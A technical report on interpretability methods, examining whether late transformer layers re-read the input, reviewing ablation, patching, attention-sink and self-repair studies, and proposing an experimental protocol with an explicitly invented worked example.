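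Cunningham and Cirone compared measures of token importance by deleting the tokens each ranked highest or lowest, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Contribution weights were the best guide to which tokens mattered, and raw attention weights were the worst. Fan and colleagues found a similar difference with images. When they kept only the ten image tokens that received the most attention from the last text token, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 25.4 on MM-Vet. When they instead kept about the same number of tokens, chosen by how much each changed the attention output, it scored 31.9, slightly above its score of 31.2 with the whole image.

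Attention sinks are the extreme case of tokens that receive heavy attention but pass on little. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vectors at sinks in five open models were 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones. Image tokens can be sinks too. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for image tokens that receive at least 100 times an even share of the attention but lie outside the object in question. In four models, such tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image at the layer where they were strongest, and passed on almost nothing.

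Zhang and colleagues then edited the keys of these tokens so that the tokens no longer attracted attention, but left their values unchanged. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token was never on the relevant object before the edit, and was on it in 47% of the images afterward. Yet accuracy stayed at 73%, and 99% of the answers matched the originals. Most of the freed attention went to the text's own sink.

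Song and colleagues cited a rise in the Hellinger distance at layer 29 of 32 as evidence for the review layer. That distance would also be large between Qwen3-VL-8B's attention maps before and after the edit, even though the model behaved almost identically. A sink that fades or moves at layer 29 could have caused the rise, but this is only a possibility because Zhang and colleagues did not test LLaVA-1.5.

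However, some sinks do contribute to the attention output. In most layers of Gemma-4, each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the text's sink often lies outside that window. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors have ordinary lengths and dominate the attention output. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) reports sinks in Phi-3 Medium that add a shared component to the tokens attending to them, and this component remains visible in deeper layers. Whether attention to a sink carries content therefore has to be measured for each model.

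### What to put in place of a missing vector

Unlike an attention map, an ablation shows whether the output depends on a given vector. But it must replace that vector with another, and the choice of replacement introduces errors.

| Replacement | How it can suggest a reading that did not occur | How it can miss one that did |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | It also removes a constant part that later layers rely on | It removes helpful and misleading content together, and the effects cancel |
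| Mean | An average of many vectors may resemble none of them | It keeps whatever all the averaged prompts share |
| Noise | Random keys and values disturb the layers above | Weak noise leaves some of the content readable |
| Vector from another prompt | It adds evidence for a different answer | It keeps whatever the two prompts share |

Zero looks like the natural choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is an arbitrary value for the model, with no reason to be neutral. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the difference from mean ablation precise by splitting a head's output into two parts:

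$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average over a set of reference prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is what changes with the prompt $x$. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

Zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its mean do not always show, even together, whether the head reads the input. One head might read nothing and add the same vector on every prompt, while another reads the word "capital". If all the reference prompts ask for a capital, the second head's mean output includes what it adds after reading that word. Zeroing either head then does damage, but replacing either head's output with its mean does none. To tell the heads apart, the experimenter needs reference prompts that ask for something else, such as a currency or a population.

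A vector from another prompt is useful because the model produced it in normal operation, but it can exaggerate an effect. Suppose a head contributes 3 logits to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris". Removing that contribution lowers the lead by 3. Replacing it with the same head's output from the question about France lowers the lead by 6, because the head now adds 3 logits in favor of "Paris".

The swap can still put the model as a whole in a state that never occurred in training. The vector at "Italy" now contains information about France, while the vectors at later tokens may already contain information copied from Italy. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work in which patching part of a vector changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway rather than the one that normally carries the information. Such a patch would be taken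 as evidence that the model reads information in a way that it never does when intact.

Ablations can still be useful evidence when different replacement methods agree, because the result is then unlikely to be an artefact of any one method. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that replacing activations with either zeros or means can push a model outside its normal range, so its researchers repeated their comparison on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with three methods. Each time, the neurons associated with a type of task mattered more for that type than for others. Nobody has published such a check for the review layer, where the evidence comes only from replacing activations with zeros.

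### One layer or every later layer

As in the earlier example, suppose layers 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model both fetch the same detail. Here, the detail adds 2 logits to the answer's lead. The table shows the effect of cutting the links to the input in different layers.

| Layers without access to the input | Fall in the lead |
|---|---|
| 24 only | 0 |
| 25 only | 0 |
| 24 to 32 | 2 |
| 25 to 32 | 0 |

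Cutting every layer from a given point onward reveals reading that single-layer cuts miss. This method finds the last layer in which the model needs the input, but later layers may still read it. For example, it suggests that the model stops reading after layer 24, but layer 25 also reads the input.

Most of the evidence from discarding image tokens has this form. *HiDrop* (2026) also found that LLaVA-1.5-7B performed almost as well when the researchers removed all image tokens after layer 24 of 32. Together with the similar results of Fan and colleagues, this is good evidence that the model can answer without the image in its last eight layers. But layer 29, for example, could still attend to the image when it is present and retrieve information that the answer position already holds.

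Removing attention from many layers at once also multiplies any side effects. If each layer's attention adds a constant vector that later layers depend on, removing attention from ten layers removes ten such vectors. A large drop in performance is then hard to interpret, as it was when Llemma's arithmetic fell to chance without late attention. A result showing no drop is much easier to trust, because the model performed just as well despite both the missing input and the side effects.

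### Whole vectors, single outputs and links

To test whether late layers use the word "Italy", an experimenter can replace the whole vector at its position, replace only what one layer adds there, or block attention from the answer position to it. These three methods can give different results for the same model.

In their experiments on logic problems, Chen and colleagues patched whole vectors. They also replaced the attention and feed-forward outputs at the positions of the facts with an average over the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time. Replacing these outputs affected the answer mainly in the early layers, but patching the whole vector at a truth value such as "True" still had an effect in the late layers.

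The two results are compatible. Late layers may add nothing useful to the vector at "True" while other positions still read the truth value that early layers wrote there. If Chen and colleagues had ablated only the layers' outputs, they would have missed that late layers use the facts.

Replacing the whole vector does not show which position did the reading. Cutting the link isolates that route, but information can still travel through all the others.

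### Backups that take over

Removing a component can also change what the remaining components do. In GPT-2 small, for example, other heads take over when the three name-mover heads are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the damage this self-repair hides in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three heads reduced the correct name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28. But removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

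Wang and colleagues found that removing the name movers caused an even smaller loss, 5% compared with about 11% here. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages, whereas Gong and colleagues define ablation as setting them to zero, which may explain some of the difference.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a head that is simply irrelevant, since removing either one changes nothing. Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, before and after removing a chosen set of main heads $S$:

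$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \text{ removed after } S) - E(u \text{ removed alone})$$

$E$ is the size of the resulting change in the output. This growth identified the eight backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best measure taken from the intact model scored 0.665. The result was specific to the name movers, since removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of about 0.40. In eight other models, circuits completed this way also outperformed circuits completed with random heads.

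Self-repair can mislead an experimenter about the late layers in two ways. If layer 24 normally reads "Italy" and layer 28 does so only when layer 24 fails, then $d(24)$ is near zero and the experimenter misses a real reading. If the experimenter then cuts both layers and the lead collapses, they might wrongly conclude that layer 28 normally reads the input. One remedy is to hold the later heads at the outputs they had in the intact run. When Gong and colleagues held the backups this way after removing the name movers, the lead fell sharply.

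### More than one route to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found redundancy on a larger scale. They gave Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the answer is "German". For each prompt, they looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer correctly.

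They froze the vectors at the name from some layer onward. On average, freezing could begin at layer 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen without changing the answer. They then passed the name through only some of the layers up to that point. The skipped layers received vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". Routes that still produced "German" contained about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding. A third of the routes in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

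When the search could continue to the top of the model, it found a different route in 80.1% of cases in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These routes ended much later, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. The averages rose to 17.7 and 20.9 when the skipped layers received a copy of the name's most recent vector instead of one about Bill Gates. In Llama, the share of alternative routes that used layers 27 to 30 rose from 1–3% to 9–15%. The depth at which a model seems to retrieve a fact therefore depends partly on what the experimenter puts in the skipped layers.

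These routes run through the name's own position, so they do not show that the answer position re-reads anything. Hochman and colleagues also leave open whether the model normally uses these routes. But because alternative routes exist, blocking one may reveal little. The skipped layers are another reason for caution, since factual recall often seems to involve a stretch of layers that don't matter between layers that do. Such a gap at the input positions could produce a gap in $d(l)$ without any separate stage of review.

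Two of their control tests address re-reading more directly. In Llama, they let the primary route finish and then replaced the name's vectors in all later layers with those of Bill Gates. The answer failed in 99.5% of cases, so other positions still needed to read the name after that point. The reverse test used Gates's vectors in the earlier layers and Merkel's in the later ones. The answer still failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen.

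The tests suggest that other positions often read the name at more than one depth. They don't establish this, because the false information about Gates in the early layers could have caused failures. Different tokens might also do the two readings, with "is" doing the first and some other token the second. And since Llama's primary routes end at layer 4.6 on average, even a second reading by the same token may not happen in the late layers.

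### An inert link from answer to question

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of how blocking attention to tokens can be very different from removing their content. They wanted to know why most vision-language models do better when the question comes after the image. At all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, they blocked attention from the answer position to the question, the image or a random stretch of text. The table gives accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items.

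| Links cut from the answer position | Question before the image | Question after the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.588 |
| To the question | 0.580 | 0.532 |
| To the image | 0.480 | 0.588 |
| To random text | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When the question came after the image, cutting the direct link from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532 (95% confidence interval for the loss: 0.020 to 0.096). The same cut had no effect when the question came first. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the answer position reads the question directly only when the question follows the image. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the loss of 0.056 is a large part of the intact model's margin over chance.

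With the question last, cutting the answer position's links to the image in every layer did not reduce accuracy, as the zeros in the table show. The model almost certainly still used the image, because on the full benchmark, with the same order, it answered all four items of a group correctly 35.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Information about the image must therefore have reached the answer position through other tokens, most likely those of the question, which can attend to the whole image.

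The same reasoning applies when the question comes first. The direct link to the question had no effect, but the model still got 27.0% of the groups right, which would be very hard without knowing the question. The image tokens can relay the question because they come after it. In a test with one picture and two different questions, the image tokens' vectors were identical across the two questions when the question came last, but their average similarity fell to 0.825 by the final layer when it came first. Abhinandan and colleagues stress that their knockout measures only what direct reading adds to whatever arrives through relay tokens.

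A study can separately measure the direct route from the image to the generated tokens and the route through the question's tokens. *What's in the Image?* (2024) asked a model to describe pictures and blocked access to the image either for the generated tokens alone or for the question's tokens as well. When text tokens could access the image only in the middle layers (20 to 40), the descriptions were about as good as the original ones. Giving the generated tokens direct access in those layers also produced better descriptions than blocking it in every layer. Evidently, some visual details never reached the question's tokens, so the generated tokens had to get them directly from the image.

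"The input is no longer read" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. If the answer survives when an experimenter cuts the late links from the answer position to the question, it does not depend on those links, but relay tokens could still deliver the question's content. To rule that out, the experimenter has to block the relays too. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did this by putting noise at every earlier position, and Yan by removing late attention altogether. Their results on capitals and three-digit sums are therefore stronger evidence than any experiment that removes only the image or cuts only the direct links. They show that the late layers can do without the earlier tokens, but not whether the intact model still uses information from them.

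### A late swap and a late restoration

Two patching results seem to contradict each other. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced "Italy" with "France" in the top third of the layers, and the models still answered "Rome". Chen and colleagues found that restoring a fact in the late layers still affected the answers to logic problems, especially hard ones.

The two experiments use essentially the same intervention. In each, the experimenter takes the vector at one word from a second prompt and inserts it at the same layer of the first. The prompt that Chen and colleagues call "corrupted" is an ordinary problem with the opposite answer, just as the question about France is an ordinary question. The difference in results must therefore come from the tasks, the layers, the models or the measures.

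The tasks differ in how early the answer position can receive the information it depends on. One head can retrieve a capital, while a two-hop logic problem may delay the first use of some facts until the model has computed an intermediate value. Another simple task resembles the capitals task. *For What Reason?* (2026) used sentences in which "so" or "yet" decides between "able" and "unable". Patching the connective in the early and middle layers changed a Llama model's output, but the effect did not last in the higher layers.

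The definition of "late" explains part of the conflict for Llama-3.1-8B, where Chen and colleagues averaged over layers 17 to 32. In 32-layer models, swapping the country before about layer 22 can still change the answer, so an effect confined to layers 17 to 21 would not conflict with that result. For Mistral-7B, which both groups used in some version, the average covers only layers 25 to 32, so this explanation fails. But a single reading could produce the average. If layer 27 reads a truth value and no later layer does, patching after layer 25 or 26 has an effect, but patching after any of the other six layers does not. An effect of 0.4 at those two layers would give an average of 0.1.

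The measures also differ in what they can detect. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz recorded which capital the model named, and Chen and colleagues recorded the change in the difference between two probabilities. Suppose a late patch moves the balance between two answers by 2 logits:

| Lead before the patch | Lead after the patch | Change in the named answer | Change in the probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
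| −6 | −4 | None | 0.03 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | 0.92 |

Both measures would show a large effect when a model's top answers are about equally likely, and almost none when one answer is far more likely than the rest. That gap in likelihood is probably wider for the capital of Italy than for a two-hop logic problem, so the same late reading of the input could go unnoticed in the first task and stand out in the second.

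Differences in certainty could also explain the correlation that Chen and colleagues found between difficulty and the late influence of the facts. If models are less certain on harder rules, a late reading of constant strength would change the probability more on those rules. Measuring the effect in logits would show whether models read the facts more in their late layers when the rules are harder.

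## An experiment that could decide between the views

Late layers seem to use the input in Chen and colleagues' logic problems but not in Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's capitals task. The two cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to settle why, but an experiment that varies only the task could. The protocol below is this report's own proposal, and no study described here has run it in full. It requires a model with open weights because each step changes vectors or attention links inside the model.

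### Tasks and prompts

The model should have ordinary attention in every layer and accept images. Qwen3-VL-8B, with 36 layers, is a reasonable choice. LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 32, is also worth testing on the image questions, because Song and colleagues report a review layer in it.

| Task | Example | What the answer position has to fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | "The capital of Italy is" | The country, or a capital already worked out at its position |
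| Copying | Eight pairs such as "mango=wood", then "The value of mango is" | One word, found by its key |
| Two-hop logic | "A is True. B is not A. C is not B. C is" | A truth value, after an intermediate step |
| Image question | "What colour is the animal beside the tallest person?" | A detail, found only after a comparison |

The copying task follows Zeng, Feng and Chen's *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026). It belongs in the set because late layers may matter a great deal for copying. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, two groups of layers in the second half of the model were necessary and sufficient for extracting a named entity from the prompt. The two groups could each read the prompt separately, or they could carry out two steps of a single reading.

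Every answer should be one token long, because the earlier tokens of a longer answer can pass information from the prompt to later ones. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) describes a method that removes the prompt's keys and values from the upper layers, so those layers can't read the prompt directly. Attention among the generated tokens in the upper layers still mattered, and apparently mattered more when fewer lower layers could see the prompt.

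Each task needs about 40 pilot prompts for choosing layer ranges and thresholds, and 200 new prompts for the test. The intact model should answer all of them correctly, by similar margins across tasks.

The experimenter should also vary the order of the parts of each prompt, since order determines which tokens can act as relays. When Ok and Lee put the passage first and stopped the answer options from attending to it, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell by an average of 16.3 points on four sets of questions, even though the answer position could still attend to the passage.

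### Cutting links and swapping vectors

The first measurement is $d(l)$, the fall in the correct answer's margin when the experimenter cuts the links from the answer position to the input at layer $l$ alone. The second cuts them across a sliding window of five layers at once, in case neighbouring layers retrieve the same information.

Transplanting a window of consecutive layers can reveal effects that transplanting a single layer does not. In Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues took the output of three consecutive layers at the final position of one prompt and transplanted it into a second prompt that asked about a different key. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Transplanting any one of the three layers alone never had this effect.

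Wide windows make an effect harder to locate, though. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) compared several widths in models with 28 and 36 layers that process video and sound. Windows of one or three layers gave shallow, noisy drops, and a window of 11 blurred the location, so the study used seven. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) recommends smaller windows for smaller models. A width of five is fairly narrow for a 32-layer model, which helps keep a pause between two readings visible.

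Cutting access to the input in every layer from a given point to the top then shows when the model no longer needs it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used both kinds of cut on a 32-layer model in which certain trigger words change the language of the output. Masking the trigger had the largest effect at the 1st and 18th layers, and masking it only in the late layers had no effect.

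The experimenter then repeats the cuts for each word separately, since two peaks may come from two different words. Geva and colleagues found this in GPT-2, where information from the relation (such as "capital of") reached the last position in early layers and information from the subject ("Italy") reached it in upper layers.

The experiment also needs to cut the links to relay tokens, both alone and together with the links to the input. For example, in *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?" and cut the links from the last position in layers 11 to 16 of what appears to be the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B.

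| Links cut from the last position | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| To the token after "medicine" | 97% |
| To "medicine" | 37% |
| To both | 8% |

The token after "medicine" seems unimportant when tested alone. With the direct link gone, however, it accounts for most of the accuracy that remains.

To find out what the answer position already holds at each depth, the experimenter patches in its vector from a prompt with a different answer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* scores such patches on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the inserted vector fully determines the answer:

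$$R = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{host}}}{\Delta_{\text{donor}} - \Delta_{\text{host}}}\right\}$$

The donor run supplies the vector, and the host run receives it. $\Delta$ is the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the host's answer. If $\Delta$ is 4 in the donor run, −4 in the host run and −3.2 after the patch, then $R$ is 0.1, which means the answer position held little of the information that determines the answer.

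Finally, the experimenter records the logit lens's top answer and margin at every layer, with and without each cut. The lens tends to show the decision later than it happens, but comparing two runs of the same model reduces this error. The comparison also helps check the code, since a cut at layer 24 can't change the lens's output at layer 23.

### Controls

As a control for each cut, the experimenter cuts the same number of links to irrelevant tokens, such as another pair in the list, in the same layers. The net effect is the fall in margin from the original cut minus the fall from the control.

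The real cut and the control may disturb the model by different amounts even if they remove the same number of links. If the real cut changes the attention output by a vector of length 5 and the control changes it by a vector of length 1, another control should add a random vector of length 5 at the same place.

A third control keeps the links and their attention weights but replaces the value vectors with those from a matched prompt. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) similarly isolates the contribution of a group of tokens without rescaling the remaining weights. But it swaps in the whole contribution from the paired prompt, so its effects can come from different weights, different values or both, whereas the control changes only the values.

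If the late effect comes from a few heads, the experiment should compare them with random heads from the same layers, as *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) does. Comparing them with random heads from anywhere in the model would mix the effect of the chosen heads with the effect of depth.

### What each view predicts

| Measurement | Late layers return to the input | Late layers only process what was gathered | Late layers read selectively |
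|---|---|---|---|
| $d(l)$ for the whole input | High early, near zero in the middle, high again late | Near zero in the late layers | High in late layers on some tasks |
| Cuts word by word | At least one word matters both early and late | No word matters late | Words that matter late usually did not matter earlier |
| Late cuts to relay tokens | Smaller effect than cuts to the input | Near zero | Large only if a relay holds the needed item |
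| $R$ at the end of the middle layers | Between 0 and 1 | Near 1 | Near 0 if the item is still to be fetched |
| Lens margin after a late cut | Falls at or before the settling layer | Hardly changes | Falls on tasks with a late fetch |
| Comparison of tasks | Late effect on most tasks | Late effect on none | Largest for two-hop logic and image comparisons |

Different views can be right for different tasks, so the experiment should produce a separate conclusion for each task. The row on $R$ is the least certain, because a model that re-reads only to confirm its answer could have an $R$ near 1 if the late reading is too weak to override a foreign vector.

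### A worked example

Suppose a 32-layer model solves 200 two-hop logic problems with an average margin of 3 logits, and the lens typically settles at layer 28. All numbers here are invented. The experimenter has used the pilot prompts to choose three windows and two thresholds. A net effect counts as near zero if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2 logits, and as a reading if the whole interval is above 0.5.

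In the late window, cutting the links to the whole input lowers the margin by 1.05 logits on average, and the control lowers it by 0.25. The net effect is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 1.6 across problems. The interval is

$$0.80 \pm 1.97 \times \frac{1.6}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.80 \pm 0.22$$

The table gives the net effects in logits, with their intervals.

| Links cut to | Layers 5–9 | Layers 13–17 | Layers 23–27 |
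|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 1.90 (1.62 to 2.18) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.80 (0.58 to 1.02) |
| Words that relate A, B and C | 1.85 (1.57 to 2.13) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) |
| The stated truth value | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) | 0.76 (0.54 to 0.98) |

The other rows show that the answer position takes the relations from the prompt early and the truth value late, and reads each only once. The first row on its own looks like re-reading because it has an early effect, a pause and a late effect before the settling layer.

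The truth value could still have arrived earlier through a relay token. To check, the experimenter replaces the answer position's vector with the one from a problem with the opposite truth value. $R$ averages 0.10 when the replacement is made after layer 22 and 0.95 when it is made after layer 27, so the deciding information arrives between those layers. Cutting the late links to the tokens between the stated fact and the answer position has a net effect of only 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.17), which indicates that the information comes directly from the fact.

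The result for this task counts as late first reading, which supports the selective view. The effect of 0.76 logits is about half a standard deviation (0.76/1.6 = 0.48) and lowers the odds of the correct answer from about 20 to 1 to about 9 to 1. If the early effect of the truth value had also been above 0.5, the result would have counted as re-reading. An interval from 0.1 to 0.6 would have left the question open, and halving its width would take four times as many problems. Problems that share the same wording aren't independent, so if there are many of them, the experimenter should calculate the interval from the averages for each wording.

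Most answers in this example would stay correct after the cut, so accuracy alone could miss the effect. When Zeng and colleagues removed the output of three layers of a real model, Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on the copying task stayed at 100%, but the correct answer's average lead over one alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6 logits.

### Models with 60 or more layers

Most of the evidence about late layers comes from models with 28 to 40 layers. The review layer, the logic problems, the scrambled capitals and the addition experiment all fall within that range. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 intervened in much deeper models, but none of them measured $d(l)$ at the answer position. The most relevant are Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, and Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*

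| Study | Model and layers | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, 80 | Replaced the vector at one prompt position with an average | Little effect in the second half |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, 64 | The same | Marked decline in the second half |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, 80 each | Patched the answer position just before retrieval | It held pointers to the answer, which the next layers followed |
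| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, 80 | Patched the answer position at every layer | The answer arrived between layers 52 and 56 |

Prakash and colleagues used stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. They took the vector at the answer position from a second story with different drinks and a different order of events. When they inserted it at layers 34 to 52, the model named the other drink from the first story. The vector evidently specified "the first drink" or "the second drink", but not which drink that was. When they inserted it after layer 56, the model named the drink from the second story in all 80 cases.

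According to Prakash and colleagues, the answer position reads the drink's token twice, at around layer 34 for the token's place in the order and at layers 52 to 56 for the word itself. This comes closer to re-reading than any other result described so far for an ordinary transformer. But they did not cut the links between the two readings to confirm a pause, and the second reading only just reaches the last third of the layers, which begins at layer 54. Any reading after that has a limited effect, because nothing the top 24 layers read from the first story was strong enough to restore its answer. They report the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers.

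In a related experiment, they also reversed the usual cut by blocking one sentence's attention to earlier sentences in all layers, then restoring it one layer at a time. This would be a useful addition to the protocol. If a late layer can read the input but normally duplicates an earlier reading, restoring only its attention to earlier sentences should bring back part of the answer.

If the protocol finds no late effect in a 7-billion-parameter model, with intervals narrow enough to count the effect as near zero, that would be some evidence about deeper models, because layers at the same relative depth seem to do similar work in models of different depths. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and every layer of Qwen2.5-14B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. Hu and colleagues found that, on three datasets, models switched from erasing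 features to strengthening them at 64% to 75% of the depth in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and at 69% to 73% in the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

A null result would still not rule out late re-reading in an 80-layer model. The last third of such a model is about 27 layers, compared with 11 in a 32-layer model, so it has far more room to fetch something and then process it. A larger model can also solve problems with more dependent steps, but the protocol excludes any that the small model gets wrong. Proportional scaling has exceptions too, such as Qwen3-32B, which combines information across tokens much later than its smaller relatives.

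Running the protocol on an 80-layer model is feasible. The windows would grow to 12 or 13 layers. A full set of single-layer cuts with their controls would take 200 × 80 × 2 = 32,000 runs per task, each producing one token. Csordás et al. and Prakash et al. both ran their largest models through NDIF, a service that lets researchers intervene in large open models remotely.

### Layers that cannot reach the prompt

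Many recent models mix sliding-window and full attention, which changes what a flat $d(l)$ means. Sliding-window layers can attend only to a fixed number of the most recent positions. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Glimmer repeats three layers with a 2,048-token window and then one with full attention. If the relevant fact is 5,000 tokens back, $d(l)$ is zero in three quarters of the layers because those layers have no link to the fact that could be cut. If the whole prompt fits into 2,048 tokens, every layer can reach the fact and the protocol works as usual.

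Information can travel further than the window by moving from token to token. Over $L$ such layers, its maximum reach is

$$R_L = L(W-1)$$

positions, so three layers of Muse Glimmer could in principle carry it 6,141 positions. DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models use such relays. They let five models keep the keys and values of only the latest 512 positions, and asked for a code word that had just dropped out of reach. With four options, Muse Glimmer chose correctly in 100% of trials, Mistral 7B in 97% and Llama 3.1 8B in 82%. Two small Qwen2.5 models managed 47% and 32%. Cuts to relay tokens are therefore essential in sliding-window models.

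In the Qwen3.5 models, three of every four layers use linear attention, which keeps only a running summary of the text. The fourth uses ordinary softmax attention, which can attend to a chosen word. Only 6 of the last 22 layers in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B can therefore do so. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) concludes that models need softmax attention to recall input from more than a few hundred tokens back. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), based on 72 trained models, found that recall improved with more softmax-attention layers.

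The experimenter should therefore compare late full-attention layers with earlier full-attention layers, not with the linear layers between them. Linear layers have no separate links to cut, but *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* shows how to isolate the values that one group of tokens contributes while leaving the queries, keys and gates unchanged. Some mixed models avoid the problem of comparing different kinds of layer because they run both kinds of processing in parallel in each block. One example is Falcon-H1-0.5B, a 36-block model included in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026).

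Mixed models also provide some of the best evidence that late layers read the input repeatedly. Zeng and colleagues found that on the copying task, Granite-4.0-H 7B relies on two of its four softmax layers, the 26th and the 36th of 40. Just before each one, a block of linear layers prepares the query that determines which entry that softmax layer reads. When Zeng and colleagues transplanted only the first block's output from a prompt about another key, the 26th layer read the wrong entry, but the final answer switched in only 3% to 6% of cases. When they transplanted both blocks' outputs, the answer switched in 90% to 100% of cases.

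The 36th layer evidently reads the list again, and its reading usually overrides a wrong one made ten layers earlier. But the model's design imposes the gap between the two readings, because all nine layers in between are linear. An ordinary transformer could read the list in any of those layers, so the result doesn't show that it would have the same gap.
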